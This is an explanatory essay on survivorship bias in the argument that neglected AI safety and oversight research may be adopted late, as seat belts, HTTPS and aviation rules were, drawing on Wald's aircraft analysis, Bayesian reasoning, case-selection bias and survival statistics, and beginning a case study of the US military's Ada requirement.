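# Survivorship bias in precedents of safety methods adopted late

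## The argument from safety methods adopted late

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted or succeeded while the other cases are out of sight. The error threatens a familiar defence of research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some safety methods, meaning devices, techniques, rules or practices that someone proposed mainly to prevent harm, became standard only decades after their invention. The usual examples are airbags, hand hygiene in hospitals, probabilistic risk assessment (estimating how likely each chain of failures in a plant or machine is) and web encryption. If those methods had to wait, the thought goes, then AI safety research that no company uses today may only be waiting too. In steps:

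1. People ignored a safety method for decades after someone first proposed it in workable form.
2. The method later became standard.
3. AI companies today ignore much of the research on how to oversee AI systems.
4. Companies may therefore use that research later.

Much research on overseeing AI concerns scalable oversight, or methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard for the human judge. Each attacks the flaws in the other's case, and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that a person who could never find a flaw alone can still recognise it once one of the systems points it out.

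### How writers on AI use the precedents

Writers on AI mostly make the argument in passing. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), engineers at the software company Red Hat, give one of the clearer versions in *Building Trust*. They count the gradual spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, among the technology industry's occasional successes at governing itself, and they give much of the credit to tools that were easy to use. As tools for AI safety mature, they write, "it's possible that widespread adoption will promote greater safety as time goes on". But they add that engineers could adopt the successful security measures without much disturbing the main product, whereas making an AI model safe may mean limiting what it can do, and companies may refuse that trade-off.

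Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* uses aviation for the same purpose, answering the objection that today's fixes will not scale to superintelligent AI. Early aircraft inspections grew over decades into strict airworthiness rules, and the essay suggests that "the same evolutionary logic" could guide standards for AI. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares the development of language models to that of cars, which gained horsepower first and seat belts and airbags later. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* uses the example of the F-16 fighter, whose designers' constraints looked idealistic until the aircraft outperformed heavier rivals. A companion essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, makes a similar argument from solar and wind power, which were "dismissed as an expensive luxury" for decades. Fighter jets and wind turbines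 are not safety methods in the ordinary sense. The two essays are about constraints that become commercial advantages, which is a narrower hope than the four steps above express.

The longest list of precedents is in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI. Its appendix lists fifty older safeguards, including rules, offices, tools and sayings, "that societies built" so that someone could refuse and someone else could check. The paper openly discusses failures, such as fraud that peer reviewers let through and banks that collapsed under supervision, but these are failures of safeguards already in place. The list could not include safeguards that were proposed but never built.

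*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state should govern advanced AI, puts its short account of the seat belt under the heading "positive outcomes", so the selection for success is explicit. It also argues that decades of debate may have been acceptable for seat belts, but AI changes so much faster that society has "just a fraction of the time". If so, a safety method adopted forty years late is a poor precedent for AI, even though it was eventually adopted.

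### A weak form and a strong form

The word "may" in step 4 covers two different claims. The weak claim is that some methods are adopted late, meaning a decade or more after someone first proposed them in workable form. A single well-documented case proves this, and survivorship bias does not affect it. The weak claim is enough to refute the view that research is worthless because nobody uses it yet. It is also enough to support a participant in the forum discussion *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, who thinks it makes sense to have ideas "sitting around" for when governments ask for them.

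The strong form is that late adoption is likely. This is the version that would tell a funder or a young researcher what to expect, and it needs a rate: of all the safety methods that people at first ignored, what share did they adopt in the end? Fifty successes out of sixty proposals would make a rate of 83 per cent. Fifty out of five thousand would make it 1 per cent, and the list of fifty would look exactly the same. (Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, settles how much weight a hand-picked case deserves.)

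Few writers on AI assert the strong form outright. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a view close to it, that safety will "take care of itself" because people will pay for it as AI enters more critical work. The essay grants this view "some truth" but rejects it in the section's heading. It also expresses a doubt that bears on step 1, that approaches which show no signs of working on current models will succeed on future ones. The seat belt worked from the start, but carmakers opposed it. We can learn little from such precedents, in which working methods were neglected, about an oversight method that companies ignore because it does not yet work.

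The burden of using a safety method is another reason for doubt. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns that developers might not even consider a method with too high an "alignment tax", meaning the extra effort, computing power and delay that a safe system requires. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research.

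People who expect safety methods to be adopted late often expect a disaster to trigger the adoption. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many industries brought in rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. In the United States, approval of drugs before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people. The paper also describes a case that fits this pattern less well. Aviation industry leaders championed the 1926 law that made some certification compulsory, because they believed aircraft could not succeed commercially without it.

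*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a shock that brought little reform. Biosecurity experts had long worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or virulent in the laboratory. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the source of COVID-19, yet in August 2025 such research was still going on largely unhindered around the world. The case is a fair reply to the claim that a shock always brings reform, but it is poor evidence of how often reform follows because, like the sulfanilamide case, it was chosen for its outcome. The supplement concludes that people should prepare now to be ready if a shock does come, which is again the weak form of the argument.

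### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, as McGill University tells it, red dots on a drawing mark where returning planes had been hit. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no dots, against the first instinct to put it on the dots. He reasoned that planes hit in the unmarked places had not come home.

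Wald worked on the problem as a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, but much of the rest of the story is embellishment. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared the story with the surviving sources and found eight technical memoranda by Wald and two vague mentions of the subject in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague. The memoranda contain no advice to the military. Casselman conceded in a postscript that his indignation had been "overblown", because a reader had pointed him to a later note in which Wallis described the reasoning. According to that note, the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, but Wald inferred that, because enemy fire was spread evenly, the parts with few holes were the vulnerable ones. The note is good testimony for Wald's reasoning, but nobody is on record describing the scene in which he talks the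 generals out of their plan. Cameron Moll made the dotted drawing much later, in the early 2000s, according to *The survivorship bias airplane*.

What Wald actually wrote is more useful here than the legend. The Center for Naval Analyses published the memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). One worked example, with invented figures, has 400 planes set out and 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that only enemy hits bring planes down and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*, however many it has already taken. Write *a*₁ for the share of all 400 planes that return with one hit, *a*₂ for the share with two, and so on. A plane survives two hits with probability *q*², so the share that took two hits, or would have taken two had the bullets been harmless,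 is *a*₂/*q*². Added up, these shares must equal the share of planes that took any hits:

*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + *a*₄/*q*⁴ = 1 − *a*₀

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the solution is *q* = 0.85, so about 15% of hits bring down a plane.

Wald then asks which parts are vulnerable. If shots land evenly, each part should receive hits in proportion to its area. If a part has fewer hits than that on the returning planes, the missing hits are on planes that crashed. The chance of surviving a hit to a part is its share of the observed hits divided by its share of the area, multiplied by 0.85.

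| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 0.98 |

The returning planes have 78 holes in the fuselage and 39 in the engines, yet a hit on the engines is nearly eight times as likely to be fatal as a hit on the fuselage.

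For this analysis, Wald needed two facts that nobody could learn from the returning planes: how many planes had set out, and how hits were distributed across all the planes, including those that were lost. He showed that the second is essential. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never have hit the second area, or every hit there may have brought the plane down, and the holes fit both explanations equally well. Wald proposed to get the distribution of hits from the known spread of the guns' fire or from trials with dummy bullets.

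Safety methods adopted after decades of neglect are like planes that returned with bullet holes. They show that a method can survive long neglect, but not how many methods were abandoned because of it. Finding that out requires knowing how many methods were proposed in total.

That number is hard to recover, because people throw away the records of what they dropped. Wald's papers were nearly lost too. Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses told Casselman that Wallis had brought him a large box of the group's loose papers. DePoy said he judged most of it not worth preserving and saved only the package by Wald. Some copies had circulated before then, and analysts had applied Wald's method to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

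### The same objection in the debate about AI risk

In a 2023 essay, a contributor to an AI safety forum accused the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun of survivorship bias in arguing that fears of AI are exaggerated. Andreessen had traced such fears back to the myth of Prometheus, and LeCun, in a public debate, had listed writing, the printing press and the train as things people once wrongly feared. The contributor reconstructed their argument as follows: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies; AI is a new technology; so people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

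Every technology on those lists is there because it turned out to be safe. The lists omit airships for mass transport and the food additives that proved carcinogenic, because the warnings about them were right. If the first line covers only technologies that turned out safe, the conclusion follows only for someone who already knows that AI is one of them, which is the point in dispute.

A commenter objected that engineers had *made* these technologies safe by trial and error, and that fire escaped from many engines before they learned to contain it. The essayist replied that one could argue equally well from airships that AI is beyond repair, but added that a bad argument for the safety of AI is no evidence that AI is unsafe. Likewise, if the strong form of the argument from late adoption fails because the rate is unknown, it does not follow that the rate is low.

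### Five outcomes, and what counts as adoption

Finding the rate means recording what became of the failures as well as the successes. A proposed safety method can be in one of five positions:

- Standard practice: people use it regularly across the field for which its inventors proposed it.
- Niche use: people use it regularly in one part of that field and seldom elsewhere, as with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification.
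- Superseded: people gave it up because another method met the same need.
- Abandoned: people gave it up for any other reason.
- Open: nobody has settled the matter by the time of the count. Statisticians call such a case censored.

Every method adopted late was once an open case, and a count made too early would have recorded it as a failure. Counting all open cases as failures therefore gives the lowest success rate the evidence allows, and counting them all as future successes gives the highest. Most scalable oversight methods are still open cases.

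The line between the first two positions and the rest depends on what "adopted" means. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI methods, the applications people build from them and the adoption of those applications move on different timescales. For the seat belt, for example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, that the federal government required belts in all new American cars in 1968, and that 65 per cent of Americans in a 1984 poll still opposed mandatory belt laws. Adoption was immediate if it means that one manufacturer fits the belt, but took nine years if it means a legal requirement for new cars, which is just too soon to count as late adoption. It took decades, as people say it did, only if adoption means public acceptance.

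A requirement can also get ahead of actual use, as the United States military's rule in favour of the programming language Ada did. So anyone who counts adoptions has to state whether they mean a requirement on paper, regular use in a niche or standard practice across a field. For example, many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set thresholds of danger and promise action when a model crosses one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that time will show whether the companies' conduct matches these documents. Safety frameworks can therefore be counted as a success today if adoption means publication, but the case is still open if it means conduct.

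## What a list of successes can and cannot show

How much a list of successes should change anyone's mind depends on how its compiler found them. Suppose engineers in some field have proposed 200 safety methods, and nobody knows whether the share that people ever adopt is 5, 30 or 80 per cent. A writer then names six that became standard after long neglect.

If the writer went looking for successes, what matters is how likely the search was to turn up six at each rate. At 5 per cent, about ten of the 200 methods succeed, and the chance that at least six do is 0.94. At 30 or 80 per cent the chance is almost exactly 1. (The calculation gives every method the same independent chance of adoption and assumes that the writer can find the successes that exist.)

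Now suppose that the writer picked six of the 200 methods at random and found that people had adopted all six. The chance of that is the adoption rate raised to the sixth power, which is tiny at 5 per cent and about one in four at 80 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief in each rate by the chance of the evidence at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Someone who starts with a belief of one third in each rate ends up with the following beliefs.

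| Adoption rate | Chance of finding six successes by looking for them | Chance that six random methods all succeeded | Belief after the search | Belief after the random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.00000002 | 31.9% | 0.000006% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.0007 | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.26 | 34.0% | 99.7% |

Finding six adopted methods by searching for successes raises the expected adoption rate from 38.3 to 39.0 per cent. Drawing six methods at random and finding that all were adopted raises it to 79.9 per cent, even if they are the same six.

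Statisticians know the problem from scientific testing. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a reporter who can choose among *N* results, each with a chance α of looking significant when there is no real effect. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − (1 − α)^*N*. By the same formula, if each of 200 methods has a 5 per cent chance of being adopted, the chance of at least one success is 0.99996.

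A longer list does raise the minimum possible success rate. Six successes among 200 proposals mean a rate of at least 3 per cent. If the writer had found twenty, the 5 per cent rate would be hard to believe, since the chance of twenty or more successes at that rate is only 0.003, but the list would still not help to decide between 30 and 80 per cent. Calculating a minimum also requires a count of the proposals. Nobody has counted those behind the fifty safeguards in *Who Can Say No?*, so that list does not establish a minimum rate.

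Few compilers ignore failures completely, but successes are often easier to find. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on weighing evidence in case studies, represents this kind of bias by a single number, ω, which multiplies the odds of finding evidence for one side. If 5 per cent of the 200 methods were adopted and ω is 20, 51 per cent of the methods a writer comes across will be successes. With the same ω, the probability of six successes in a row is 0.018 if the true adoption rate is 5 per cent and 0.93 if it is 80 per cent, so six successes favour the higher rate by about 51 to 1. Without bias, they would favour it by nearly 17 million to 1. A biased list is therefore still informative, but only to readers who have a rough idea of ω, which compilers of precedents do not report.

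### Selection on the outcome

When researchers choose cases because those cases had the result to be explained, social scientists call it selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) showed how this changes the explanations researchers reach. Geddes was concerned with causes, while the example of the 200 methods is about rates, but writers use safety precedents for both. They credit easy tools for the spread of HTTPS, or a disaster for the requirement that drugs be approved before sale, and expect the same causes to work for AI.

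Geddes argued that studying only the countries that grew fast shows what they have in common, which is half of the information needed, because the slow-growing countries may have had it too. Her main example was the claim that repressing organised labour helps a poor country to grow. Scholars had based this claim on a few successes, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had curbed their unions during their years of fastest growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars.

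Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across the developing world the figure was 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative. Geddes did not think such a simple test refuted the claim, since other influences might hide a real effect. But she pointed out that the pattern that had persuaded people disappeared once the sample included slow-growing countries.

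The East Asian scholars chose the region they knew, rather than choosing cases by growth. But growth there averaged 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 in Latin America and 1.0 in Africa, so choosing the region was close to choosing cases for their high growth. Precedents from aviation carry a similar risk. People often draw on aviation because it became so safe, and a method proposed there may have had better prospects than the same method in a field with a poor safety record.

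Geddes' second example concerns the belief that disasters bring reform. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that military threats from abroad helped to cause nearly all revolutionary crises. Skocpol included some contrasting cases for other steps of the argument, but none for this one. Geddes therefore looked at Latin American countries whose villages and landowners fitted Skocpol's description. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Bolivia's defeat in 1935 preceded its revolution of 1952. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, and Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a defeat. A test of the belief about disasters would likewise have to start from a list of disasters, though most writers start from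 a list of reforms.

The year a history ends can also bias it toward the outcome being studied. The economist Albert Hirschman's account of inflation in Chile ended in 1961, when the rate was 10 per cent, down from 84 per cent in 1955. He suggested that the country's rival groups would learn that pushing up prices was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. A history of a safety method that ends with its adoption has the same weakness if people later drop the method.

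Geddes still saw a use for studies of successes. They can show in detail how something came about and suggest causes nobody had thought of, but they cannot test those suggestions. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, extends the warning to researchers who do not care whether their findings hold elsewhere, but also finds that misunderstandings sometimes hold up the debate.

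### How failures drop out of sight

A sample can consist mostly of successes even if nobody picks them on purpose. The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell argued this about business in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from the firms they can observe, which are the ones that survived while many others failed. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors.

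Survivorship bias makes risky practices look better than they are. In an invented example, 100 cautious firms each earn 10 per cent a year. Of 100 bold firms, half earn 30 per cent and half lose 10 per cent, so the bold firms also average 10 per cent. If the losing firms close, anyone who studies only the remaining 150 will find that bold firms earn three times as much as cautious ones.

Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". Histories of late adoption often feature an inventor who persisted through decades of indifference. Historians are less likely to write about someone who was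 just as persistent but whose method nobody adopted.

Better records would not entirely solve the problem. Krakovsky reports Denrell's finding that people describe the same decision as visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Similarly, people can call a neglected safety method ahead of its time once it becomes standard, and call an equally good one impractical if it never does.

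Everett Rogers, a leading researcher on how innovations spread, criticised his field for a "pro-innovation bias". In most studies, researchers assumed that everyone should adopt the innovation, and soon. Rogers attributed this partly to funding, since agencies that promoted innovations paid for much of the research. Successful innovations were also easier to study because researchers could interview the people who had adopted them, whereas failed ones left little to study. An influential early study of hybrid corn also contributed to the bias. The corn was profitable for every Iowa farmer in the sample, but few later innovations had so clear an advantage.

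Rogers recommended that researchers study an innovation while it is still spreading, before they know the outcome, and that they compare a success with a failure among the same group of people. He also insisted that people may have good reasons to reject an innovation. Some safety methods do not work or have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a low adoption rate would not prove that people neglect safety.

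### Lists of failures

Collecting failures does not correct a list of successes if the compiler chose the cases because they failed, since the new list then has the same fault. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists technologies, mostly not safety methods, that someone did not pursue despite apparently having a strong incentive to. The group has investigated three: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It has yet to investigate eleven more, from chlorofluorocarbons to the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

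For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for tempting technologies that people resisted by brainstorming, asking other people and searching through writing on related topics, and then choose a promising example. The list includes only resisted technologies, so three cases would be about as easy to find if people resisted one tempting technology in fifty as if they resisted half of them.

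AI Impacts' main question is when people resist pursuing valuable technologies, so Geddes' problem with causes applies. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when backed by enforceable regulation. Testing this would also require cases of technologies that went ahead despite hostile norms. The essay acknowledges another weakness, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits of the three technologies, and therefore how tempted anyone was to pursue them.

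Even the number of failures depends on what counts as a case. Nuclear power is on the list because countries such as Italy rejected it, although France built a lot of it. It counts as one failure if a case is a technology in a country that rejected it, but as none if a case is a technology worldwide.

Combining a list of successes with a list of failures does not give a success rate either. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. Suppose someone gathered 160 abandoned safety methods just as diligently and added them to a list of fifty successes. The success rate in the combined list would be 24 per cent, but a few more weeks of searching would lower it if they turned up failures and raise it if they turned up successes. Epidemiologists compare separately gathered groups of sick and healthy people in case-control studies. If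 they choose both groups well, they can learn which exposures are associated with a disease, but not how common the disease is.

### Open cases

A complete list of proposals would solve these problems, but it would still include some proposals whose outcome was not yet settled. In the early 1980s, Rogers suggested the seat belt in the United States as an example of an innovation that had failed to spread, because use had levelled off at about 20 to 25 per cent. He had the facts right, but the outcome was not yet settled, and writers now cite the seat belt as a success.

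Doctors face the same difficulty when they calculate a death rate while some patients are still in hospital. *Host factors, inflammatory markers, and clinical outcomes of Naegleria fowleri meningoencephalitis* covers 200 patients with a brain infection caused by an amoeba. When the researchers closed the database, 61 patients had died, 73 had recovered and 66 were still under treatment. Among the patients with a known outcome, 45.5 per cent had died. The death rate would be 30.5 per cent if everyone still under treatment survived and 63.5 per cent if they all died. The paper describes its estimates as converging, but this range is 33 percentage points wide.

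Suppose people proposed ten safety methods. They adopted three, after 5, 15 and 30 years, and abandoned two, after 10 and 20 years. The other five are still open, 8, 12, 25, 35 and 40 years after they were proposed. Counting the open cases as failures gives an adoption rate of 3 in 10, or 30 per cent. Excluding them gives 3 in 5, or 60 per cent. Counting them as future successes gives 8 in 10, or 80 per cent.

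Counting only closed cases limits the data to known outcomes, but it favours whichever outcome is recorded sooner. *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing* found that deaths as a share of closed cases were greatly inflated in some countries, and that one likely reason was that those countries did not track recoveries as they happened. Adopting a safety method leaves a standard, a law or a product, but people seldom announce that they have abandoned a method. Many failures are therefore still listed as open cases, so a success rate that excludes open cases will tend to be too high.

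A better approach is the Aalen-Johansen estimate, which uses each open case for as long as it has been observed. If a method is still open at age 8, we know that it had no outcome in its first eight years but know nothing about its ninth. The estimate also allows for competing risks, which are events that prevent the event of interest. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with breast cancer data, where a patient who dies of something else can no longer die of breast cancer. Here, the event of interest is adoption, and abandonment is the competing risk.

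The calculation takes two steps at each age when people adopted a method. Find the share of methods that were still undecided just before that age, neither adopted nor abandoned. Then multiply it by the fraction of the methods still under observation that people adopted at that age. The sum of these products is the estimated share adopted so far:

share adopted by age *t* = sum of *S*(just before *t*ᵢ) × *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

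Here *S* is the undecided share, *n*ᵢ is the number of methods still under observation at age *t*ᵢ, and *d*ᵢ is the number adopted at that age. The sum runs over all adoption ages up to *t*.

| Age | What happened | Methods under observation | Undecided share just before | Added to adopted share | Adopted share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Adopted | 10 | 100% | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 10% |
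| 10 | Abandoned | 8 | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 15 | Adopted | 6 | 78.75% | 78.75% × 1/6 = 13.1% | 23.1% |
| 20 | Abandoned | 5 | 65.6% | 0 | 23.1% |
| 30 | Adopted | 3 | 52.5% | 52.5% × 1/3 = 17.5% | 40.6% |

People adopt one of the ten methods when it reaches age 5, which leaves 90 per cent undecided. Observation of another method ends at age 8 while it is still undecided, so eight remain at age 10, when people abandon one. The undecided share falls by an eighth, to 78.75 per cent. Observation of another undecided method ends at age 12, which leaves six at age 15, when people adopt one. This adds a sixth of 78.75 per cent to the adopted share and leaves 65.625 per cent undecided. The abandonment at age 20 reduces the undecided share by a fifth, to 52.5 per cent. Observation of another undecided method ends at age 25, which leaves three, and the adoption at age 30 adds a third of 52.5 per cent.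 The adopted share is then about 41 per cent.

The result is easier to understand if each method starts with a weight of 10 per cent. When an open case drops out of observation, the methods still under observation share its weight equally, since they are the best available evidence of what will happen to it. By age 30, each remaining method has a weight of 17.5 per cent.

A simpler calculation, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, treats abandoned methods as if they were still open and gives 50 per cent. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes such an estimate as the risk of the event if nothing else could happen first. Here, that means half of the ten methods would have been adopted by age 30 if nobody ever gave up on a safety method.

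The 41 per cent estimate covers only adoption within thirty years. The two oldest open cases together account for another 35 per cent, so the eventual rate could be anywhere from 41 to 76 per cent. So few methods reach age 30 that a single outcome can change the estimate greatly. If people had abandoned the last method instead of adopting it, the estimate would be 23 per cent. The calculation also assumes that young open cases will fare as the older ones did, which may be wrong if newer proposals are better, worse or more numerous. Finally, it treats abandonment as final, like death. If people sometimes revive a method they had given up, some of the abandoned cases are really open.

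### Why delays among successes do not give the rate

Two quantities determine how many methods people have adopted by a given time:

P(adopted by time *T*) = *p* × *F*(*T*)

Here *p* is the share of methods that people will ever adopt, and *F*(*T*) is the share of those that they adopt within time *T*. If *p* is 40 per cent and people adopt half of those methods within twenty years, they will have adopted 20 per cent of all methods by then.

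Medical statisticians use this formula for diseases that never recur in some patients, whom they call cured (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*). Here, the counterpart of a cured patient is a method that nobody will ever adopt.

The same count can fit very different rates of eventual adoption. If 20 per cent of methods have been adopted after twenty years, the eventual rate could be 20 per cent, with every success already counted, or 80 per cent, with three quarters of the successes yet to come. A method that is still unadopted after twenty years looks the same in both cases.

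It is natural to hope that the known delays of successful methods will settle the matter. They cannot, because *p* drops out of the calculation. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density of a delay of *t* among eventual successes. For a method that people have adopted by time *T*, the density is

*p* × *f*(*t*) / (*p* × *F*(*T*)) = *f*(*t*) / *F*(*T*)

Two fields might each produce 1,000 proposals, with one eventually adopting 900 and the other 90, but with successes taking equally long in both. A historian who charts the delays of the successes will draw the same curve for both fields, with a little more scatter in the second. The curve therefore can't show what share of proposals were eventually adopted. Neither can an average delay in medicine, if researchers measured it only on treatments that reached patients.

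Such delays are an unreliable guide even to *F*. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, discuss data that include only people who have already had the event, such as the time from first symptoms to death among patients who have died. The sample leaves out patients who will die later, so the delays in it are too short. Similarly, a 2026 study of successful safety methods first proposed since 1990 cannot contain a delay of more than 36 years. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, the distortion is greatest while an epidemic is growing, because so many infections are recent. The same applies to a field in which researchers propose more methods every year.

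If *F* is known from elsewhere, we can use the formula to estimate *p* from the share of methods adopted so far. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* describes a death rate calculated this way, which weights each case by the share of fatal outcomes that should have occurred by now. Suppose that researchers proposed 100 methods ten years ago and another 100 thirty years ago, and that people have adopted 20 of the 200. If a fifth of eventual successes come within ten years and four fifths within thirty, the 200 proposals count as 100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.8 = 100. The estimate of *p* is then 20 per cent, twice the raw figure of 10 per cent. This calculation requires a full count of proposals and their dates, which a list of successes does not contain.

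Without outside knowledge of *F*, the only remedy is to wait. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues state that observation has to continue past the longest delay that any eventual success would have. In their example, a trial of leukaemia treatments, relapses, deaths and failed treatments were still occurring when they cut the data off after one year, and the curve showed no sign of a cured group. The full data covered more than seven years and ended with over a year in which no patient had such an event. They also describe a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates, in which early estimates of average survival could be meaningfully higher or lower than later ones. For safety methods, a delay of forty years among the known successes means that observers have to wait at least forty years before they can count an unadopted method as a failure.

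### Precedents as proof that late adoption is possible

A defender of the precedents can correctly reply that nobody offered them as a sample, only as proof that late adoption sometimes happens. The example of the 200 methods could include a fourth possibility, that people never adopt a method they have long ignored. Under that possibility, the chance of finding a late success is zero, so by Bayes' rule one real case rules it out. Precedents also provide some evidence about *F*, since they show that delays can be long.

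But one case is enough to show that late adoption is possible, and further cases add almost nothing. A funder also can't judge from possibility alone whether research is worth paying for. Suppose that a method would do a thousand times as much good as it costs to develop, provided that people adopt it. The research is worth funding if the chance of adoption is 1 in 100 but not if it is 1 in 2,000, and the precedents are compatible with both. If the stakes in AI are so high that even a tiny chance is enough, as a defender may argue, then the case for funding rests on those stakes and owes little to precedents such as the seat belt.

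A past success also shows only that success is possible in similar cases. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for historical efforts that resembled work on the risks of advanced AI. It sought people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without widespread concern among scientists, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. The researchers followed up 20 leads, spending about half an hour on each, and found no clear example. None scored as high as their best earlier case, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Six might qualify on closer study, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes.

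The cases differed from work on AI risk most in how much feedback people got. Even those who at first seemed to have none usually had some way to learn from their mistakes. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be so common that AI researchers will get it too, or that AI may be an unusual problem. The search was brief and the scores were subjective, so history may still contain closer parallels. The results do show that a precedent's value in defending AI research depends heavily on how similar the two are.

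The likeness also matters because, without it, people can cite the same precedents for any neglected method, whether it is good, useless or harmful. A funder with enough money for ten of the 200 methods cannot use the six successes to decide which ten to fund.

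## The United States military's Ada requirement

Ada, a programming language, is one of the best-documented safety methods that people dropped or confined to a niche. The United States Department of Defense commissioned it in the 1970s, required it for its own software in the 1980s and stopped requiring it in 1997. Like the seat belt, Ada is one hand-picked case, but its records are detailed enough to show how hard it can be to decide whether people adopted even a single method.

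### What Ada was for

The department's main motive was cost. Its spending on computer systems rose by 51 per cent between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware became much cheaper, according to *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study that the department commissioned. *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, cites a 1974 estimate that developing software would cost more than $3 billion a year. Projects used so many programming languages that building good tools for each was uneconomic and programmers could not easily move between projects. Often only the firm that had built a system could maintain it.

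The usual figure of 450 programming languages and dialects in use at the Department of Defense before Ada was only a guess. Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues (1995), in *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages Currently Used in the Department of Defense*, traced it to a 1970s paper by David Fisher, technical adviser to the group that drew up the requirements for Ada. Fisher had written that there were at least 450, and that nobody knew whether the true number was 500 or 1,500. When Hook and colleagues contacted him, he did not recall anyone making a systematic count. GAO put the number at over 300.

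The Department of Defense concluded that no existing programming language met its needs for computers built into larger systems such as weapons. In 1977 it paid four contractors to produce competing designs, and in 1979 it chose the one by Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull. The language, named Ada, became a military standard in 1980.

The case for calling Ada a safety method rests on its built-in checks. Suppose a programmer reserves space for ten sensor readings and the program tries to store an eleventh. A program in C, Ada's main rival, does not normally check for this, so it may overwrite whatever comes next in memory and continue with corrupted data. An Ada program checks the position before storing the reading and signals an error, which the programmer can handle with a recovery procedure. Ada's compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, performs other checks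 before the program runs. If a programmer declares heights in feet and heights in metres as separate types, the compiler rejects code that adds one to the other, even though the machine stores both as ordinary numbers.

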